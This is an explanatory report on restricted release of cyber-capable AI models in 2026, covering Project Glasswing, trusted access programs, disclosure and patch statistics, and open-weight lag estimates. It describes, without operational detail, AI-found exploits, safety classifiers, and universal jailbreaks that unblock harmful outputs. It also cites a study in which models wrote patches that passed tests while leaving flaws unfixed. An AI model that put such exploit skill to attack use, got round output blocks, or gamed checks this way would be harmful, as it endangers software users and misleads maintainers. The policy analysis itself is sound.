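# Restricted Release of AI Models with Dangerous Cybersecurity Skills: Trusted Access and the Blocking of Harmful Outputs

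## Why some AI models are no longer released to everyone at once

Restricted release means giving an AI model, or its full abilities, to selected users while everyone else gets a limited version or nothing. In 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI adopted it for models with strong cybersecurity skills. Such a model can read the code of an operating system or a web browser, find mistakes that human reviewers missed for decades, and write programs that use those mistakes to break in. Both the people who maintain the software and criminals want that help. The developers therefore use a gate, meaning rules about who gets the model, and a block, meaning technical measures that stop the model from doing certain things for the people who have it.

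AI models have gained cybersecurity skills quickly. Developers often measure these skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on such challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Five months later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did not release to the public. Anthropic judged that the model showed AI could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

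### One flaw, from discovery to patch

OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls and other network equipment, has a reputation as one of the most secure in the world. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in it. When two computers exchange data over the internet, each confirms which pieces it has received. OpenBSD failed to reject certain invalid confirmations, so an attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

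A mistake of this sort is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Until Anthropic reported it, this one was also a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system. Here it would be the invalid message that crashes the machine. OpenBSD published a patch, a correction to the software, on March 25, 2026, thirteen days before Anthropic announced the model.

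Outsiders can check part of this account. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) looked up the entry in OpenBSD's public list of fixes and then the changed code, a small new check surrounded by lines up to 27 years old. So the flaw was real and about as old as Anthropic said. We have only Anthropic's account of how the model found it.

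That account comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The team placed a program in an environment cut off from the internet, gave the model about a paragraph of instructions asking it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work alone. The model read the code, picked out a possible flaw, ran the program to test for it, and wrote a report. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

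A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are public and patched, but remain on machines whose owners have not updated. They had Mythos Preview write exploits for old, patched flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The two exploits they describe in detail each cost less than $2,000 and took less than a day, while skilled researchers used to need days or weeks for such work.

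### Why the same skill serves both sides

Someone who wants to fix the OpenBSD flaw and someone who wants to use it to crash OpenBSD machines must do the same work to find it. Finding vulnerabilities is therefore dual use, meaning it helps both defense and attack, and the task alone does not show the user's purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to repair the code or an intruder who plans to attack a system that runs it.

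Letting a model find flaws but never write exploits would still hinder defenders, who use exploits to learn which flaws are urgent. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, another operating system. Carlini and colleagues admit that from reading the code they might have thought existing protections made it harmless, and a defender who thought the same might have given it low priority. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that those protections did not apply and that an outsider could take complete control of a server.

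A model's skill at finding vulnerabilities does not always rise together with its skill at exploiting them. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic described its model Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In one test, Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on the same test. The test setup left out the sandbox, a layer of isolation that a real browser puts around web pages, so these exploits would not necessarily give an attacker access to an ordinary user's computer. Opus 4.6's weakness at writing exploits limited some of the misuse that access restrictions and output blocking now have to prevent.

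According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for its cybersecurity skills, which came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, any developer that makes a model much better at programming should expect it to become better at cyberattacks too.

The model also lowers the expertise that an attack requires. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run their own code on a remote machine, went home, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Help beyond what existing tools and weaker models already give an attacker is usually called uplift. Much of the case for restricting a model depends on how much uplift it gives to people who could not have carried out an attack alone.

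### Between full release and none

Releasing tools to everyone has helped computer security before. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When they were first run at large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find vulnerabilities faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers also became a standard way to secure open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually become a standard security tool too, but they worry that attackers could gain the advantage during the transition if developers release models carelessly. A full release is also hard to correct, especially for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it.

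At the other extreme, a developer can withhold the model permanently or until it has better safeguards. OpenAI did so temporarily in August 2026, after announcing that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "high" in its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported the resulting delay of OpenAI's next model, Astra. Withholding a model keeps it from outside attackers unless they steal it, but also prevents outside defenders from using it to fix security flaws.

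A staged release widens access in steps, which gives the developer time to look for misuse between them. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, publishing a small version in February and the largest in November.

A restricted pilot gives a chosen group access to a model's full abilities. When the pilot becomes a standing arrangement with applications and identity checks, it is usually called a trusted access program. Such a program gives verified users a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot use. The companies disagree about how widely to offer this access. Anthropic began with a few dozen organizations it chose. OpenAI responded to similar risks by trying to reach many more defenders, with stricter verification for stronger tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the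 cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the principle as broad access that "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The difference has since narrowed, as OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber, its specialized model of November 2026, to a small number of approved customers. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) attributes this to the danger of the model reaching the wrong hands.

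The remaining option is to release a model publicly but block dangerous uses. Everyone may use the model, but safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems, watch for dangerous requests and keep the model from answering them. In June 2026, Anthropic combined blocking with restricted access by releasing one underlying model under two names (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Fable 5 went to the public with the blocks in place, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders with the cybersecurity blocks lifted. OpenAI did something similar in September, when it released Astra broadly, as GPT-6 Astra, without making all of the model's cybersecurity abilities equally available, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

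### The argument for favoring defenders

Policy researchers had argued for these middle options by 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. Their approach, called differential access, shapes who gets AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities to give defenders an advantage over attackers.

Supporters of trusted access object that developers tend to restrict a capability if an attacker could do enough harm with it, without asking which defenders could use it safely. Refusing everyone cannot completely keep the capability from attackers. They can use open-weight models that trail a little behind the best ones or steal a stronger model, and a state's intelligence service can build its own. Defenders who depend on what a developer agrees to sell them don't have these options. A ban on everyone therefore leaves them facing attackers with better tools, and the danger grows the longer the ban lasts.

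Differential access works on a scale. The developer promotes access to weak capabilities, for instance by publishing the model openly or helping defenders adopt it. It manages access to stronger ones through identity checks and controls on what each user may do. It denies access to the most dangerous ones by default but makes exceptions for a few defenders, which separates the approach from simple withholding. The developer chooses defenders based on how securely an organization can handle the tool and how much depends on that organization. A software supplier whose repairs protect all its customers has a stronger claim to access than a small business that would protect only itself.

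The case for giving selected defenders early access depends mainly on two assumptions, that attackers will get comparable capabilities before long and that these defenders can use their access to repair systems. If attackers would not get such capabilities, refusing them to everyone would harm defenders much less. Many organizations lack the staff and money to use AI tools even when these are freely available, and the strictest form of restricted access excludes most of them, leaving them dependent on whatever their suppliers fix. Widening access also adds risk, since each new user is another route by which the capability could leak.

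### The April 2026 decision and its condition

Anthropic took a strict approach with Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and instead gave it to a group of technology companies and maintainers of critical software under the name Project Glasswing. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) put the group at roughly 50 organizations. Anthropic's stated reason was the differential access argument that such capabilities would soon spread to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that defenders needed to start first. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities that the company's researchers had found with the model still had no patch.

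A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also advertising it. Willison raised this suspicion but set it aside, partly because people with nothing to sell were noticing the same change. He quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, who said that AI-written security reports had gone from obviously poor to good and real about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Both were describing AI tools in general, so their accounts support concern about the trend more than any particular claim about Mythos Preview.

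Anthropic wrote that it eventually wanted all its users to have "Mythos-class" models, its term for models at least as capable as Mythos Preview. It first needed to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and it planned to test these on a less risky model in its Claude Opus line.

This condition covered only the safeguards that block harmful outputs. Anthropic did not tie wider release to the number of flaws defenders had repaired, although it had restricted access to give them time for repairs. It also set no error rate for the safeguards to meet and named no outside body to judge them. On June 9, nine weeks later, the company declared the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Fable 5. Its announcement described the April condition as safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", which is a higher standard than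 progress. Anthropic also conceded that it could probably never rule out universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that unblock a whole class of harmful behavior. It aimed instead to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. Anthropic therefore counted safeguards as reliable even if they sometimes failed, and it alone decided how much failure was acceptable.

### Timeline, February to November 2026

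- February 5: OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot program.
- April 7: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to Project Glasswing.
- April 14: OpenAI added access tiers and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to customers in the highest ones.
- May 7: OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.
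- June 9: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- June 12: The US government used export controls to make Anthropic take both models offline, Cyber Security News reported.
- June 26: OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in stages after the government asked for controlled access, also according to Cyber Security News.
- July 1: Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported the return of both Anthropic models.
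- Early August: OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking abilities, as Axios reported.
- August 10: OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two access tiers for approved defenders.
- September: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly, with some cybersecurity abilities restricted, Campus Technology reported.
- October 6: Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into it.
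- November 5: OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the company's newest specialized model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
- November 9: Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offered Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to organizations that apply and qualify.

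## What the first restricted pilot did and found

Project Glasswing began with eleven outside launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom; Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, which sell network equipment or security products; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the newcomers worked in power, water, healthcare or communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect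 more than 100 million people.

Members could scan their own code and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic also expected them to test finished programs without seeing the source code, and to run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on their own systems. By June, many partners were also using the model to write patches and check new software before release. One bank used it to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

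Anthropic paid for most of the pilot. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also donated $2.5 million to the open-source security groups Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits could pay for a model to find flaws or draft patches, but only the much smaller donations could pay people to do checks and repairs.

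In return for the secrecy around the model, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which repairs it could disclose. It published an initial update on May 22, halfway to that deadline. The update includes detailed figures for the open-source software Anthropic scanned itself. It also includes the total number of flaws found in the partners' own products and a few examples, but not the total number fixed.

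### One flaw's path to a repaired machine

One of the most serious flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates a device uses to check that a website belongs to, for example, a bank. A fake site would then have looked legitimate to a victim.

To triage a suspected flaw of this kind, one of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, reproduces the problem and decides whether it is real and how severe it is. Anthropic or the firm then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. Anthropic does this because maintainers were already flooded with poor AI-written bug reports.

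The next step is disclosure, a private report to the software's maintainers. Under the rules in force in 2026, they have 90 days before Anthropic aims to publish the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company includes a draft patch where it has one and tries to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports. Small teams need an agreed pace. Anthropic (2026) lists 13 separate vulnerability records for wolfSSL alone on its public dashboard, and some open-source maintainers have asked the company to slow down.

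The maintainers then write, test and release a patch, as wolfSSL's maintainers had done by May 22. Anthropic put the average time to patch a severe flaw at two weeks. But that average can only include flaws already patched, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 severe ones reported to them, so the average over all 530 will be much longer.

Installation takes two more steps for a library like wolfSSL. Device makers have to build the corrected version into their products, and then the owners have to install the update. DIGIT's *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long this last step takes. In 2026 Anthropic usually waited about 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If the 87-day figure from Moody's, the credit rating company, is typical, many machines are still vulnerable when attackers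 can read how the flaw works.

Suspected flaws pile up at triage and again at repair, where the process needs skilled people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 suspected flaws by October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

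AI could in principle also shorten the repair queue by writing patches. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, using the versions of ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 offered to verified security professionals. They asked for patches to six severe and complex flaws, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program does. Both models had a low success rate. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and the study did not test Mythos Preview. But the result suggests that AI-written patches need review by people who know the code, who already have too much to do.

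### Shorter deadlines from 2027

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, cut the time maintainers get from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others. The new limits apply to reports sent on or after January 1, 2027. The wait between a patch and the full technical details falls from 45 days to 30.

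*AI找漏洞太快* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, summarized the reasoning. A 90-day limit made sense when a flaw could stay private for a long time and two researchers seldom found the same one. AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the flaw during that time, so waiting protects users less than it used to. Anthropic will negotiate longer schedules when a flaw can't be fixed quickly, for example in some critical infrastructure.

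This argument is reasonable, but a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to work on repairs. Anthropic's backlog already included severe flaws that were past the 90-day limit and still unpublished. It gave their maintainers another 30 days and said that from January 1 it would publish any that were still unrepaired. Some projects will presumably hurry, but if a project can't repair a flaw in time, publication will alert users and attackers at once.

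### What the numbers count

News stories about Glasswing often treat two groups of flaws as one. The first group is flaws in the partners' own software. Anthropic reported in May that the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and that most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say who rated the severity of the ten thousand, and outsiders cannot check the total.

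Anthropic found the other group by scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes counts for each stage for this group. The table's May figures are from Anthropic's dashboard, as reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures are from a later version of the dashboard. The definitions follow Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

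| Stage | What Anthropic counts | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Each distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produced, before any check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed | A suspected flaw that an outside firm judged real, even if already known or unlikely to get a fix | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported | A finding sent to the maintainers, with or without a check by a person | 1,596 | 5,087 |
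| Patched | A reported flaw for which the maintainers have since released a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Installed | A fix that users have actually applied | no count | no count |

Of the 5,087 findings reported by November, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without independent triage, some at the maintainers' request. As a result, the rows do not each count a subset of the row before. Anthropic warns that these 3,225 findings may include false positives (supposed flaws that are not real).

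By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of them. The reviewed candidates are not a random sample, because Anthropic has the severe ones reviewed first. Confirmation also requires only that a bug exists, not that anyone needs to fix it, so a bug that the maintainers consider harmless still counts.

Reviewers confirmed more of Mythos Preview's findings than of its severity ratings. As of May, the model had rated 6,202 candidate flaws high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these and found 1,587 real, but agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 1,094, or 62% of those examined. Anthropic applied that share to all 6,202 candidates to predict nearly 3,900 severe flaws. The prediction assumes that the unexamined candidates are as likely to be real and severe as the examined ones.

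The May figures are more encouraging when broken down by severity. Maintainers had patched 14% of the severe flaws reported to them (75 of 530), but only about 2% of the rest (22 of 1,066). They appear to have used their limited time to fix the severe flaws first.

### The critical review of Anthropic's ledger

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a public ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. While a flaw is secret, its entry shows a cryptographic fingerprint of the details, so outsiders can later verify that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the project since April. He criticizes it harshly in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

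According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, the ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, or 5,276 after removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Of these, Anthropic had marked 217 (about 4%) as fixed, had reported another 4,866 that were not marked fixed, and had yet to report 193. Garrity also compared the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%, but nobody had checked most of those candidates, so nobody could have been expected to fix them.

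Even 4% is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard for the same day lists 629 patched flaws, 12% of those reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, found that the 217 were those of the 629 marked "fixed" in the ledger. Delay may explain some of the gap, since Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure period ends, often weeks after the patch. Garrity traced 442 entries in CVE, the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. That is about twice the number marked fixed, which also suggests an undercount, although a flaw can have a CVE entry before it has a patch.

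The denominator is uncertain as well. Many of the 4,866 reports were recent. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had counted only 2,096 reports. If Anthropic sent the rest at about the time it listed them, more than half of the maintainers' 90-day periods were still running. Many reports also went out unchecked, so an unknown number describe no real vulnerability and will never get a fix.

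So 4% is a poor measure of how many real flaws the project has fixed, and it leaves out the partners' own products entirely. But the criticism that repairs are slow still holds. In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because the 90-day period had barely begun, some patches had escaped its count, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches counted by November were for flaws reported by May 22, they would cover only about 40% of the 1,596 reports sent by that date, after more than five months. The real share could be higher, because some of those reports were surely duplicates or mistakes, or lower, because some of the patches must be for later reports.

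Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of its own findings. A flaw that somebody else already knew about would appear as withdrawn. Garrity therefore misread the rise in duplicates from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. In November, it counted 3,225 direct reports after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If the two figures measure the same thing, maintainers had received well over a thousand reports that were duplicates or that Anthropic later withdrew.

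The experience of Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, shows how unchecked reports can burden a project. According to Poireault, Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and had worked through some of them by November 6. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still undecided. In May, he had received five findings presented as confirmed, but after hours of checking, only one minor flaw remained. One project can't establish an error rate for the other 679, but about three of its reports were wrong for every one that was right, which is far from 94.2% right.

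Garrity also argued that the danger had been exaggerated, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws in his catalog. That evidence is weak, because the number would be low whether the flaws were never very useful to attackers or private disclosure had worked as intended, with fixes ready before attackers learned of the flaws.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of its review. KIberblick points this out but confirms the review's individual numbers. KIberblick also has a commercial interest, since it runs a small AI scanning service. It checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before sending it to a maintainer, and it reports that maintainers fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it sent. That figure is KIberblick's own, and 120 reports are easier to handle than 5,000. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment on the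 VulnCheck review when his article appeared on November 11.

### Signs of faster patching at large companies

Companies that fix their own code don't have to wait for volunteer maintainers. In its May update, Anthropic cited three partners as evidence that patched software was reaching users faster. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft had said its number of new patches would "continue trending larger for some time". Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before.

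These statements suggest that the companies are fixing more flaws, but only the one about Oracle is about speed. A company could release five times as many patches because it found five times as many flaws, without fixing each one any faster. Anthropic also did not say how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview rather than from the companies' other AI tools and large security teams.

The clearest result came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike the total of ten thousand, this number includes only vulnerabilities that were fixed, and Mozilla, rather than Anthropic, decided that each was worth fixing.

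Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. Open-source maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws by November. The businesses' flaws may well have been easier, but Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that businesses were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Having staff with the time and authority to change the software mattered more here than access to the strongest model.

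### Help for open-source maintainers

Anthropic has therefore moved some of its support from finding flaws to repairing them. In May it partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process bug reports. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund. Its grants go to organizations that help maintainers patch known flaws in widely used projects, automate scans and repairs in a way other projects can copy, or redesign software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic began with a few large pilot grants to learn what works.

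The $35 million consists of credits for using Claude. An organization that already employs capable engineers can do a lot with them, but they are less useful to a volunteer with no free time, because the test by Mierczuk and colleagues gives little reason to expect that the model can do the whole repair alone. The fund would help most if engineers could use the credits to save time, for instance by having the model reproduce a reported flaw or write the test that a patch must pass.

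OSS Scanner, launched in October, offers open-source projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. Enrolled projects receive the model's reports without waiting for a person to review them. This removes the queue at Anthropic by moving the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges this burden and says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. The condition is sensible, but it leaves out the projects with the fewest people.

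### What the pilot can show without a comparison group

There is good evidence that the model finds real flaws in important software. Outside firms reproduced thousands of its findings, and the published records include flaws in Linux, the web server nginx, the database PostgreSQL and the encryption library OpenSSL. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had withheld the details and was in effect saying "trust us". That complaint still applies to the partners' results, but it applies less to the open-source results, because other people can inspect each published flaw.

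It is much harder to tell whether restricting the model helped. Showing that early access made software safer would require knowing what similar organizations achieved over the same months with models already on sale. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Schneier went further, saying it was simply untrue that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. The Mozilla result is evidence against his view, but the two searches were of different versions at different times, and Anthropic did not say how much effort went into each. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. That supports Anthropic's claim about the model's skill at attacking more than its claim about finding flaws.

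The choice of members also makes the pilot's effect harder to measure. Anthropic picked organizations with important software, many of them rich companies with experienced security staff. These organizations would probably have patched more in 2026 anyway, because cheaper AI tools were improving and the warnings about Mythos Preview were widely known. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly count that increase as an effect of the pilot.

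The June expansion made better evidence possible because about 150 organizations joined roughly two months after the first 50. Anthropic could have compared members with organizations still waiting over those two months, looking at how many severe flaws each group fixed and how long repairs took after discovery. The groups differ, but accounting for each organization's record from before April would correct for some of the differences. Neither the May update nor the June announcement contains such a comparison.

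After six months, Anthropic launched a wider program in October to help defenders. It wrote then that its partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). The pilot had made flaws much easier to find, but the people who repair them were still scarce.

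## How long the defenders' head start lasts

A head start is the time defenders have with a capability before attackers get something comparable. A restricted pilot is worthwhile if defenders use that time to close the flaws that matter, which means getting fixes onto people's machines. A vulnerability report alone "does not protect an organization", as OpenAI acknowledges in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

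Suppose a defender finds a flaw *d* days after the pilot begins. The maintainers take *p* days to patch it, users take another *i* days to install the patch, and attackers get a comparable model on day *L*. The fix arrives in time only if

*d* + *p* + *i* < *L*.

If the defender finds the flaw after day *L* − *p* − *i*, the head start was too short for that flaw, however good the model is. Attackers still have to find the same flaw and choose to use it, so an attack may not follow.

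For software as a whole, how fast flaws turn up also matters. Programmers keep making new mistakes, and each stronger model finds old ones that the last model missed. If flaws turn up faster than maintainers can repair them, *p* grows with the backlog, and a longer head start only postpones the problem.

### How far open-weight models trail

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic forecast that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic presented the forecast as the continuation of a long-term trend and showed no calculation. One way to check the forecast is to measure how long open-weight models have taken to match closed ones. Open-weight models matter most for *L*, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

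*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gives the first estimate of this lag by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some requiring ten years' experience, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was also tested on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks on its own. This range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

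AISI considers the range result the weaker evidence. AISI has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or could not keep a long task going. The ranges also lack the active defenders of a real company network. AISI warned that the estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

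Price may matter to attackers as much as skill. AISI compared the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both solved every time. At list prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and the DeepSeek model $0.28.

The next open model did not at first repeat the April jump. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the British institute tested it together with its American counterpart, CAISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The strongest closed models wrote exploits that could run an attacker's code for an average of 20 flaws, while K3 did so for none. The testers had switched off the closed models'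 safeguards, so the results compare the models' skills rather than what the public could get from them.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. The research group Epoch AI combines several cybersecurity tests into one index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this index, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. For general AI ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The measured lag depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Open models may do better on tests whose questions their developers can see, so public benchmarks could understate the head start.

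### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, narrowed the gap that the July tests had found. The company announced the model in October and published its weights on November 4, after trying to make it worse at hacking.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rising steadily during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces the behavior that succeeds. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

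Moonshot then compared the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a version trained without the filtering. Each had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

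The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still scored almost 48 percentage points higher than K3. That gain fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which hacking skill came along with general programming skill. The removal also did little to limit what attackers could download, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. All these figures are Moonshot's own.

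Moonshot says open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and that closed models released three or more months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro. It adds that open weights also help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. If every open-weight developer followed Moonshot's principle, defenders could count on a head start of about three months. But the principle is voluntary, and Moonshot judges its own compliance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for safety testing. Part of the measured lag therefore results from choices by a few companies, which they could reverse.

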